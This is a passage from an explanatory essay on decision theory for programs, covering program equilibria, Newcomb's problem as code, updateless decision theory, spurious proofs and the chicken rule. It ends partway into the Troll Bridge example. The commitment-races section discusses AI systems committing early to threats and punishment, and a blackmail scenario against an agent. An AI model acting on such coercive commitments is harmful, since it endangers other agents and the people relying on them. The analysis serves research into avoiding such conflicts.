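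The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the standard for a different reason. He doesn't accept that the better-paid choice is always the rational one. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even though most people who do so leave with $1,000 and most who take one box leave with $1 million. His objection matters less in a program game, because a player chooses her program before any opponent reads it. The program's text therefore helps to cause the opponent's action, and she should count that effect even under causal decision theory.

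### When a good predictor gets the smaller share

A program can also lose out to an opponent that knows it will respond sensibly. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a game they credit to Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing.

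One player is a human. The other is an agent that can simulate the human perfectly and picks the number that will earn it the most. The human doesn't know the details of the agent's program but has heard that it is a powerful predictor, so the human writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because anything higher would earn it nothing. The human could not safely claim all 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0. Soares and Fallenstein find it "unsatisfactory that increased predictive power can harm an agent".

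The agent loses partly because the human knows its policy. Against any fixed number, an agent that predicts the number does at least as well as one that doesn't, and a human who knew nothing about the agent might have written 5. But the human's knowledge doesn't hurt every agent. The table shows what happens with several policies when the human knows the agent's policy and chooses the best number against it. The last column shows what the same policy earns against someone who always writes 9.

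| Agent's policy | Human's best number | Agent's payoff | Agent's payoff against a fixed 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write whichever number pays it most, given the human's number | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Always write 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Always write 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Write 10 minus the human's number if that number is 5 or less, otherwise write 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The same, but accept claims of 6 to 9 half the time | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

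An agent that always writes 9 benefits from being known, while the agent in the first row suffers because the human knows it will give way. Under the last two policies, the agent can still predict, but the human has no incentive to claim too much. Under the last policy, a human who claims 9 gets it half the time, for an average of 4.5, which is less than the 5 available for claiming half.

With either policy in the number game, the agent gets less than 1 from an opponent who always claims 9, because it has to turn down a dollar to punish greed. FairBot can be readable and firm in the Prisoner's Dilemma without giving anything up, because when its opponent defects, defecting in return is both the punishment and the best reply.

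### Races to commit first

If one player is going to give way, the other gains by committing to a high number first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this gives agents a reason to commit as early as possible. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat even if the other player made the threat only because they expected the agent to give in. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

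Moving "first" here depends on how much an agent has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. A program that always writes 9 has in effect moved first, because it ignores its opponent, while a program that predicts its opponent and then replies has moved second. Thinking longer can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, although both agents would benefit if both learned more before committing.

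The danger is that both commit before learning about each other. Two programs that always write 9 both get nothing. *The Commitment Races problem* gives a subtler case. Two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most she could have gained.

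The number game shows how these standards can conflict. Suppose the players may claim fractions, and Column can use at most $5. The Nash solution gives each player $5. Row could get at most $10 and Column at most $5, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two thirds of that maximum, or $6.67 for Row and $3.33 for Column. If Row insists on $6.67 and Column on $5, their claims add up to more than $10 and both get nothing, though neither was trying to take more than a fair share.

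One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that agents are under pressure to commit before they have done the thinking that would show them the danger. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might only need to change its code. He isn't certain that the problem is big. How much it matters depends partly on whether agents can learn about each other before any commitment becomes irreversible.

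### Do different cooperative programs get along?

Players who want the same outcome may still choose different programs to achieve it. Oesterheld studied this in his 2022 note for DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot. He found that, with one change to PrudentBot, any two of them cooperate and form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot and each of these four programs defect against each other, except that the ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates outright.

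PrudentBot needs the change because it normally requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld has PrudentBot accept a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.05, any θ up to 0.95 works, but with a θ of 0.99, PrudentBot defects while FairBot cooperates 5% of the time. PrudentBot's owner then gets 0.15 on average and FairBot's owner gets −0.05.

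Some of the pairs cooperate for simple reasons. CIMCIC only has to prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and that implication follows directly from the code of the ε-grounded FairBot, without Löb's theorem. Oesterheld calls the results reassuring because people could arrive at these designs independently. But his proofs mostly ignore limits on proof length. He notes that the details of the proof search matter more for PrudentBot and raise open problems.

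All four programs are also designed for full cooperation, while the folk theorems allow many other equilibrium outcomes. Suppose Column wants the outcome in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates 60% of the time. His program cooperates with that probability if Row's program always cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If Row submits FairBot, FairBot finds no proof that Column's program is certain to cooperate, so it defects. Column's program therefore defects too, and both players get 0. Both would have got more from either player's preferred outcome.

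Barasz and colleagues list this kind of conflict among their open problems. The natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining game, without providing a way to settle it. Barasz and colleagues find it easier to imagine that two agents with each other's source code would agree to cooperate than that three would agree on how to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts the split.

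## How does the model represent a predicted choice?

Unlike the opponents in a program game, a predictor need not have preferences. It forecasts what the agent will do and acts on the forecast. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. There are two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and a closed box B. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A highly accurate predictor has already put $1 million in box B if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this except what the prediction was.

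*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts two arguments from Nozick that both look valid. The first is that if an agent takes both boxes, the predictor probably foresaw this and the agent will probably get only $1,000, so it should take only box B. The second is that the contents of the boxes are already fixed, and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than box B alone, so the agent should take both. Nozick found that people split almost evenly, with many on each side thinking the other side silly.

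Here is the problem as a world program, a program that computes the outcome of the whole situation:

```
def newcomb(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    box_b = 1_000_000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    move = policy()
    return box_b if move == "one" else box_b + 1_000
```

The program calls the agent's policy twice, first to predict the agent's choice and then to make it. A deterministic policy gives the same answer both times, so the program returns $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. No such policy makes it return $1,001,000 or $0.

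A Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy has almost the same program:

```
def copy_dilemma(policy):
    mine = policy()
    other = policy()
    return payoff(mine, other)
```

This returns 2 if the policy is to cooperate and 0 if it is to defect. Unlike two CliqueBots, the copies don't read each other's code. They act alike only because they run the same program. Causal decision theory still favours defection, because it holds the copy's action fixed while varying the agent's own. Soares and Fallenstein object that this comparison includes impossible cases, in which one copy cooperates and the other defects.

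### Choosing the policy for which the world program returns most

Env(policy) is the number a world program returns when it runs with a given policy. A simple decision rule is to run Env on every available policy and choose the one with the highest result. An agent that follows this rule one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. The rule needs no special account of how the prediction depends on the agent, because the world program already calls the policy both to make the prediction and to make the actual choice.

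The programmer Wei Dai proposed a close forerunner in August 2009. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an agent with source code S that has preferences about what happens in a world program P. When S receives an input X, it considers how P would run if S returned Y on X, for each possible output Y, and returns the output with the best expected result. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

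Dai's agent considers how its choice of output affects both P's direct calls to S and any differently written subroutine in P that always gives the same output as S. The agent has to work out that such a subroutine agrees with S, which can be hard. Dai assigns this job to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and leaves open how it would work.

The first version picked an output for each input separately. Dai later revised it to pick a whole policy at once, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal definition. For each policy f, the agent computes

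EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world programs, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. It finds the policy f* with the highest total. Only then does it look at its input X, and it returns f*(X). The theory is called updateless because the agent doesn't revise its probabilities in light of X before choosing.

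Dai's example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March. An AI starts with $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the AI is asked to hand over its $100. If it lands tails, a predictor adds $10,000 to the AI's balance, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid after heads. Assuming the predictor is always right, paying leaves the AI with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. An AI that first takes into account that the coin landed heads compares only $0 with $100 and refuses, whereas the updateless AI pays because that policy has the higher average.

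### A predictor that is sometimes wrong

Real predictors make mistakes. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever policy the agent has. In the program, this means adding a line that reverses the prediction with probability 1 − p. The expected payoffs are then:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000p
- Two-boxing: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p)

One-boxing is better when 2,000,000p is more than 1,001,000, so the break-even point is p = 0.5005.

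| Accuracy p | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Env can favour one-boxing even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. It does so if a one-boxer's chance of finding box B full is more than a tenth of a percentage point higher than a two-boxer's. But a predictor can have a good record even if its prediction doesn't depend on the agent's policy. If 90% of people one-box, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody is right 90% of the time, but it fills box B for two-boxers as well, so they leave with $1,001,000.

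In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent's choice has to match the agent's more reliably, because the payoffs are closer together. If the opponent takes the same action as the agent with probability q, cooperating earns 3q − 1 and defecting earns 3 − 3q, so cooperating is better when q is above 2/3. Soares and Fallenstein use a figure of 90% to show that their argument doesn't need a perfect copy. At that level, cooperating earns 1.7 and defecting earns 0.3.

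None of this changes the causal theorist's advice. Whatever the accuracy, the prediction has already been made and the second box adds $1,000.

### A line that overwrites the move

The program makes it easy to see where the causal theorist's calculation differs. It is as if she added a line after the prediction:

```
def newcomb_with_override(policy, override):
    prediction = policy()
    box_b = 1_000_000 if prediction == "one" else 0
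    move = policy()
    move = override
    return box_b if move == "one" else box_b + 1_000
```

The new line discards the policy's answer and puts another in its place. The predictor has already filled the box on the basis of the policy, so it can't take the replacement into account. There are now four possible results:

| | Override: one-box | Override: two-box |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy: one-box** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
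| **Policy: two-box** | $0 | $1,000 |

The causal theorist compares the two payoffs within each row, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both rows. The Env rule compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, because the move and the policy always agree in the original program.

The usual formal version of causal decision theory represents the situation as a graph of causes and effects. To evaluate an act, the theorist cuts the links between the act and its causes, sets the act, and works out the effects. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an introductory page on Dai's theory, describes the resulting decision as "magic" because nothing in the model causes it.

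A program is sometimes overwritten after it has been predicted or copied. Suppose a machine runs a one-boxing program, the predictor fills box B, and then a cosmic ray flips a bit in the machine's memory so that the machine takes both boxes. If the predictor couldn't foresee the ray, the machine's owner gets $1,001,000. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein accept that if a programmer can edit one of two copies after they are made, causal decision theory is right to advise her to make it defect. With the payoffs used here, she gets 3 instead of 2.

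One could conclude that the two sides disagree about the environment, not about rationality. If an agent can change its move in a way the predictor can't foresee, the program with the extra line is the right one and two-boxing is correct. If the agent can only have one policy or another, and the predictor reads whichever it has, the original program is the right one and one-boxing is correct.

### Does the notation assume the answer?

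A causal theorist can reject this diagnosis. She can accept that the original program describes the situation correctly, that her policy is two-boxing, and that she will therefore get $1,000, without believing that anything will overwrite her move. She uses the extra line to work out what taking the second box would cause, much as an engineer asks what would happen if a valve were open without expecting it to open by itself.

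Her main reply is that the Env rule assumes what it is supposed to show. By maximising over `policy`, the rule lets one choice set both calls, including the one the predictor made yesterday. But the question was what to do now, when the prediction has been made and the agent can't influence it. The program shows which policy leaves its owner richer, which nobody disputed. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that a rational agent should therefore follow that policy. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, causal theorists say that we shouldn't think less of an agent for landing in a situation that punishes rational dispositions.

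This reply seems right but incomplete. Writing the problem as a program doesn't refute causal decision theory, because someone still has to decide which part of the program the agent's choice is allowed to vary. But the notation does rule out the confusion of varying the move alone while claiming that the predictor sees every variation.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that follows causal decision theory and can rewrite itself before someone copies it and makes it play against the copy. If it does nothing, both will defect and the agent will get 0. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2, so causal decision theory recommends the rewrite. After the copying, the same theory advises against it, because rewriting one copy has no effect on the other. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision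 theory as commitment* therefore suggests treating such recommendations as cooperation with one's past self, without changing the theory of choice.

Commitment doesn't remove the disagreement when the predictor already has the agent's source code. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who has obtained an agent's original code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself after he gets the code but before he decides. If the original code would lead the agent to commit to refusing, he can work this out and won't release the virus. A causal decision theorist's agent sees no point in committing, because nothing it does now can change the code he is reading. It would pay, so he releases the virus and it loses $100 million.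 The advice to commit in advance therefore also depends on whether the agent treats the blackmailer's analysis of its old code as something its present choice determines.

### Which call is the agent?

If the predictor works by simulating the agent in full, a causal theorist may have a causal reason to one-box. The two calls to `policy()` receive the same input, so the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real participant. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* points out that if it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

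*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) works out the result for an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing if the agent is the simulation, and $1,000 less if it is the real participant. On average, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. Even if the probability of being the simulation were only 1 in 1,000, one-boxing would still be better by $1.

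The argument works only if the simulation cares how much money the real participant gets. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) notes that the simulation will presumably cease to exist soon after deciding, so it can't spend the money. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes the two as separate entities that are "tethered together" and have common interests, which is a further assumption about what the agent values. A human agent also has to assume that a simulation of her would be conscious, since otherwise she could infer from her own consciousness that she is the real one. The argument also doesn't apply if the predictor makes its forecast by proving a theorem about the agent's code, because it then runs no simulation.

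### No program can predict every program

So far the agent hasn't known the prediction. If the predictor announces it first, the agent's policy becomes a rule for responding to the announcement, and an accurate prediction has to be one that the agent would fulfil after hearing it. With two possible moves there are four deterministic policies:

| Policy | Accurate announcements |
|---|---|
| Always one-box | "one" |
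| Always two-box | "two" |
| Do what was predicted | "one" and "two" |
| Do the opposite of what was predicted | none |

The predictor can make an agent with the third policy take either action by choosing which prediction to announce, but any prediction it announces to an agent with the fourth policy will be wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) concludes that if an agent has the fourth policy, the predictor either isn't accurate or doesn't announce its prediction.

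Secrecy doesn't protect a predictor whose own code the agent can run. Suppose `predict` is a program that takes any agent's source code and forecasts its move. By the quining technique, one can write an agent that applies `predict` to its own text:

```
def contrarian(me):
    return "two" if predict(me) == "one" else "one"
```

Like the program that runs its opponent and then does the opposite, this agent makes any forecast wrong. `predict` can avoid a wrong forecast only by never giving one, which happens if it works by running the agent, because the two then run each other forever. So no program correctly predicts every program. Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem uses the same trick. If some program could always tell whether another program eventually stops, one could write a program that runs that checker on itself, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the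 answer is "runs forever".

The result shows only that each predictor fails on some agents, so it doesn't rule out good predictors. If every agent has to answer within a million steps, a predictor with enough extra time can predict any of them by running it to the end. An agent like `contrarian` can't make this predictor fail, because it runs out of steps before `predict` has finished.

A deterministic agent faces the same limit when the predictor has the advantage. In a comment on *Extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, Scott Garrabrant describes a predictor that simulates the agent and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes the agent won't pick. A deterministic program can never win the dollar, but a program that chooses by tossing a coin the predictor can't foresee wins it half the time.

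### An agent that can simulate its predictor

The remaining case is an agent with more computing time than its predictor. The extra time costs the agent nearly a million dollars in a version of Newcomb's problem credited to Gary Drescher and known as "agent simulates predictor". The agent has time to simulate the predictor and learn whether box B is full. Since the contents no longer seem to depend on its choice, it takes both boxes. The predictor doesn't have time to simulate the agent, but it can work out by general reasoning that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty.

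*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalises this with a model due to Slepnev. The predictor searches for proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, up to a length limit N. It fills box B if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. Otherwise, including when it finds no proof either way, it leaves the box empty. The agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) with no length limit. It looks first for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and it takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, but the predictor uses a stronger system, ZFC, which can prove that PA is sound.

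1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can follow it step by step and prove how it ends. The agent can therefore prove whether box B is full.
2. Suppose it is full. PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and the agent takes both boxes. It can't have found a proof that one-boxing pays that much, because it would then have one-boxed for only $1,000,000, and PA would have proved something false.
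3. Suppose it is empty. No action pays $1,000,000 or more, so for the same reason the agent finds no proof that leads it to expect so much. It does find a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000, and takes both boxes.
4. The agent two-boxes in either case. ZFC can prove this briefly, so for large N the predictor finds the proof and leaves box B empty.

The agent gets $1,000. If the two exchange proof systems and search limits, the agent searches ZFC up to length N and the predictor searches all of PA. The agent can no longer follow the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes. It can't prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, because it would then two-box, and the predictor would prove that it did and leave out the $1,000,000. The highest payoff it can prove is $1,000,000 for one-boxing, so it one-boxes and gets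 that amount.

A commenter on the post defends the first agent, arguing that its proof system can't prove the predictor's system consistent, so perhaps the agent has no good reason to trust the prediction and is right to two-box. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves "if I one-box, I get nothing" but not "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000".

Seen from outside, the first agent has done badly, because a one-line program that returns "one" would get $1,000,000 from the same predictor. But this predictor, like DupocBot, rewards only a policy it can verify, so a one-boxer too complicated to analyse would get nothing. The payoff then depends on more than the policy, so Env(policy) is no longer well defined and the world program has to take the agent's source code as its argument.

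An agent might make itself easier to predict by choosing a policy before working out what the predictor will do. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposes a remedy of this kind, which raises the question of how early the agent should choose. If it chooses after very little thought, its beliefs about the consequences are still chaotic and it may pick a bad policy. If it thinks for too long, it learns the prediction and is in the same position as the first agent.

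## What would a fixed program have got by choosing otherwise?

The Env rule can compare policies because `policy` is an input to the world program. Before the comparison starts, someone has to go through the program and mark every place where the agent's choice enters. An agent that is part of the program it reasons about gets no such help. Here is Newcomb's problem as a closed world program, which takes no inputs and contains the agent as an ordinary subroutine:

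```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    box_b = 1_000_000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    move = agent()
    return box_b if move == "one" else box_b + 1_000
```

If `agent` is deterministic, `world()` has exactly one value, just as 7 × 8 does. If the agent one-boxes, the statement "`agent()` returns two" is false in the same way as "7 × 8 = 54", and it isn't clear what `world()` would return if it were true. But the agent seems to need this information to choose. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) describes such an agent as controlling a program with no parameters.

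A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if a fixed computation had a different output. The "if" of ordinary logic can't replace it, because "if the agent chose X, then Y" counts as true for any Y when the agent doesn't choose X. Vladimir Slepnev's post on updateless decision theory (UDT), *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), gives the example that a different choice "would have caused Santa to appear".

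True conditionals can even lead an agent to the worse option. Suppose action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5, but the agent believes that action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays 5. It takes action 2 and gets 5. Both beliefs are true as conditionals, the first because the agent never takes action 1.

*Embedded Agency* points out that conditional probability is undefined for an action the agent is certain it won't take. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action, which in this case is zero divided by zero.

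### Acting on proofs about one's own action

Slepnev's earlier post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), replaces true conditionals with provable ones. His agent has its own source code and that of `world`, and it searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if `agent()` returns a, then `world()` returns u". It then takes the action that appears with the highest u. Researchers call this a proof-based agent.

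In Newcomb's problem, two such theorems follow from the code of `world` alone, without any look inside `agent`:

- If `agent()` returns "one", then `world()` returns 1,000,000.
- If `agent()` returns "two", then `world()` returns 1,000.

The agent one-boxes if it finds these two and no others. A commenter on the post worked out why it finds no others. For the action it really takes, a sound proof system proves only the real payoff. Now suppose the system proved two different payoffs for the other action. Together they would amount to a proof that the agent doesn't take that action, and from there a few more lines would prove any payoff at all, including one higher than the agent really gets. The agent would have found that theorem and taken the other action after all. (This assumes that the length limit leaves room for the extra lines.)

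The agent can't make this argument itself, because the argument relies on the proof system being sound. If it could, it could prove which action it takes, and then prove anything about the action it rejects.

Nobody has to mark where the agent appears in the program. If the predictor runs a differently written routine that provably gives the same answer as `agent`, the agent can prove the same two theorems and still one-boxes. When every call to the agent is explicit, though, the proof search adds little, because one could replace the calls with each action in turn and see what the program returns, as Slepnev conceded to a commenter.

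### How an agent proves that $10 is worth nothing

Slepnev's agent is protected because it considers every payoff it can prove for an action and goes by the highest. An agent that acts on the first suitable proof it finds can go wrong in a much easier problem. It may take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about the money:

```
def world():
    return 10 if agent() == "ten" else 5
```

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that searches for a proof that, for some amounts x and y, taking the $5 pays x, taking the $10 pays y, and x is more than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect the search to fail, since the $5 is the worse choice.

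Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds this proof or another that ranks the $5 higher, and it takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets 5.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can establish this from the code of the two programs.
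5. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The logic is correct, since PA is sound and P is true. But P's second half is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and it doesn't take the $10 because it has proved P. Such a proof is called a spurious proof, and the puzzle is known as the five-and-ten problem. Searching longer doesn't help, because the argument holds for any sufficiently long search.

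Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to the comparison between actions. An agent can avoid it by taking any action that provably meets a fixed goal, such as getting at least $7. To take the $5, it would need a proof that taking the $5 pays at least $7. But it would then take the $5 and get only $5, so the proof's conclusion would be false, and a sound system has no such proof. This agent acts only on conditionals whose "if" part comes true. However, someone has to set the goal well, because with a goal of $3 the agent may take the $5 instead of the $10.

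Realistic agents rarely prove that an action is the best possible, but Fallenstein shows that the problem also arises for an agent that takes a fallback action unless it can prove that another is better. If the fallback is to take the $10, the agent can still prove that taking the $10 is worth less than taking the $5, and so take the $5.

### Which proof does the agent find first?

The agent with the default needs a proof to take the $5 but not to take the $10. When an agent instead treats its options alike, the result depends on the order of its search. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, studies agents that can ask an oracle whether PA proves a given statement. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and keeps the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest kept payoff.

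Suppose its list for the $10 note starts with 0 and its list for the $5 note starts with 5.

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. PA then also proves that it doesn't take the $10, and therefore that taking the $10 pays 0.
2. The agent checks 0 first for the $10, so it keeps 0. For the $5 it keeps 5.
3. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
4. So if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it does.

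Step 2 is the weak point. It goes from "a proof exists" to "the agent acts on that proof", which is justified in PA only if PA proves that the agent looks for a proof of "the $10 pays 0" before it looks for a proof of "the $10 pays 10". Without some such condition, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that knowing its own search order can be dangerous for an agent of this kind.

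Searching for short proofs first works in the five-and-ten problem, because the natural proof that the $10 pays 10 takes only a line or two, but it can fail in a more complicated world. The natural proof has to follow the code of `world`, so it gets longer if the $10 comes at the end of a long computation. The spurious proof can skip that computation and hardly grows, so if the computation is long enough, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

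*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) describes a case in which a separate program supplies the proof. The agent checks any proof it receives, and if the proof validly shows that one action is best, the agent takes that action. The supplier searches only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5, although action 2 would really yield 10. If the supplier finds this proof, the agent takes action 1 and the statement comes true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Because the proof is valid, it passes the agent's check. Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these models with Slepnev, compared the supplier to someone with "motivated skepticism": it never asserts anything false, but it skips every natural proof until it reaches the one it is looking for.

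Real hardware sometimes fails, but allowing for a little uncertainty about the agent's behaviour does not always solve this problem. *Embedded Agency* gives an example in which an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path, and that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would do many other foolish things too, so the agent expects going right to end badly and therefore always goes left. The probabilities are all well defined, but those for going right describe what happens to a broken agent. Slepnev raised another difficulty in the discussion of his 2012 example. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's copy would have to deviate at random on the same occasions. Building that in requires marking all the copies by hand, which proof-based agents were supposed to make unnecessary.

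### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov proposed a rule, known as playing chicken with the universe, that blocks spurious proofs. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks for each action whether PA proves that the agent won't take it. If so, the agent takes that action at once.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* combines the rule with a halting oracle, which the agent uses only to ask what PA proves, so its searches need no length limit. The agent has three steps:

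1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that PA proves would follow from it. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

In the two-note problem, PA proves from the code of `world` that taking the $10 pays 10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 pays 0, the two results would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, so PA would prove that too. The agent's first step would then make it take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, it has no proof that the $10 pays 0, so the agent uses the natural payoffs and takes the $10. The argument from Löb's theorem now fails at the start, because a proof of P would no longer lead the agent to take the $5.

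The same reasoning shows that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first step never takes effect in any of these cases, but having it in the code keeps PA from proving that the agent won't take a particular action. PA therefore can't prove what the agent will do, even though the agent is deterministic. Slepnev showed that if PA proves some action is the best, the agent takes it.

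Benson-Tilsen proves that the payoff his agent keeps for an action is always either the real one or the first on its list. If the agent keeps a false payoff, PA must have ruled the action out, and then PA also proves every other payoff for it, including the first. So the danger comes from lists that start with a low payoff. He shows that the agent is guaranteed to take the best action, whatever the real payoffs are, if and only if every list starts with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because if PA ruled out an action, the agent would credit it with the highest payoff and so favour it. The theorem covers worlds in which the payoff depends only on the action and PA can prove the payoff of each action.

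Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. An agent that works with probabilities could take any action it gives probability zero, but in one such framework this may only raise the action's probability to something infinitely small.

The rule can also keep two similar agents from proving that they will act alike. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma submit agents that differ only in which action they check first. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that each agent takes neither action, so each would take the action it checks first, and one would cooperate while the other defected. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule this out. It therefore can't prove that if one agent cooperates, so does the other, and neither agent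 can use that link in choosing. In the discussion of his 2011 post, Slepnev said that he and his colleagues had a good account of "fair" problems, where the payoffs of actions are easy to prove, but none of even slightly unfair ones, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma between players who aren't alike.

### Modal updateless decision theory

A later version, modal updateless decision theory, builds the rule into the order of the search. The agent starts with the best outcome and checks, for each action in turn, whether PA proves that the action leads to it. It takes the first action that passes. If none does, it tries the second-best outcome, and so on down to the worst. If every search fails, it takes a default action. The agent in Slepnev's model of "agent simulates predictor" searched this way.

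It needs no separate chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, PA would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then stop in the first round, at this action or at an earlier one that also provably leads to the best outcome. Since PA is sound, the agent would get that outcome, so a proof that rules out an action can't lead it to a worse one. The procedure can be written as formulas of provability logic, with every statement about the agent's own action inside a box, so the method for computing matches between modal agents applies too. *A primer on provability logic* lists the posts, from November 2014 to early 2015, in which researchers worked out the theory's properties.

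The main result covers problems in which the outcome provably depends only on the action. For each such problem, there is a true axiom that, when added to PA, ensures that the agent gets the best outcome available to any agent. The axiom can state which outcome each action leads to. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best outcome, so its search stops there at the latest. It can't stop earlier, at a still better outcome, because the agent would then take the corresponding action and, since the system is sound, get more than the best outcome available.

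A stronger version of the result doesn't need an axiom that states the answer, which may look like cheating. It instead uses a general statement that PA, and a long enough tower of systems built on it, is consistent. Another version shows that modal updateless decision theory does at least as well as a rival on a given problem if its proof system can prove what the rival does there and what payoff the rival gets.

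The results allow a different proof system for each problem, and no single system is enough for all of them. Any fixed version of the theory still loses on a fair problem that gives a lower payoff for whatever action a copy of it would take.

Other problems fall outside the results altogether. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills box B exactly when it can prove that the agent one-boxes. The content of the box then depends on what can be proved about the agent, and modal updateless decision theory takes its default action. The researchers who studied this case at first thought they had proved something else, and found the mistake when a program that computes such results gave a different answer.

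### The bridge and the troll

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the chicken rule itself leads to trouble, and the post *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the bad reason is that the agent's logic is inconsistent:

```
def world():
    if agent() == "cross":
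        return -10 if provable("0 = 1") else 10
    return 0
```

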